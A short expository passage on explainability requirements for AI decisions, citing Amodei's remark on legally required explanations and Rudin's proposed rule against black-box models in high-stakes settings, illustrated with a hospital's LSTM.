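Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, notes that the law requires certain decisions to be explainable. A faithful account of each decision might meet this requirement, even if nobody could explain the whole model.

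For high-stakes decisions, Rudin proposes a stricter rule that would ban a black box unless its user can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* predicts that this rule would rarely, if ever, allow black boxes. A hospital could not satisfy the rule with a partial explanation of its LSTM. If researchers found a short explanation that predicted patients' outcomes as accurately as the LSTM, the hospital would have to use it instead of the LSTM.
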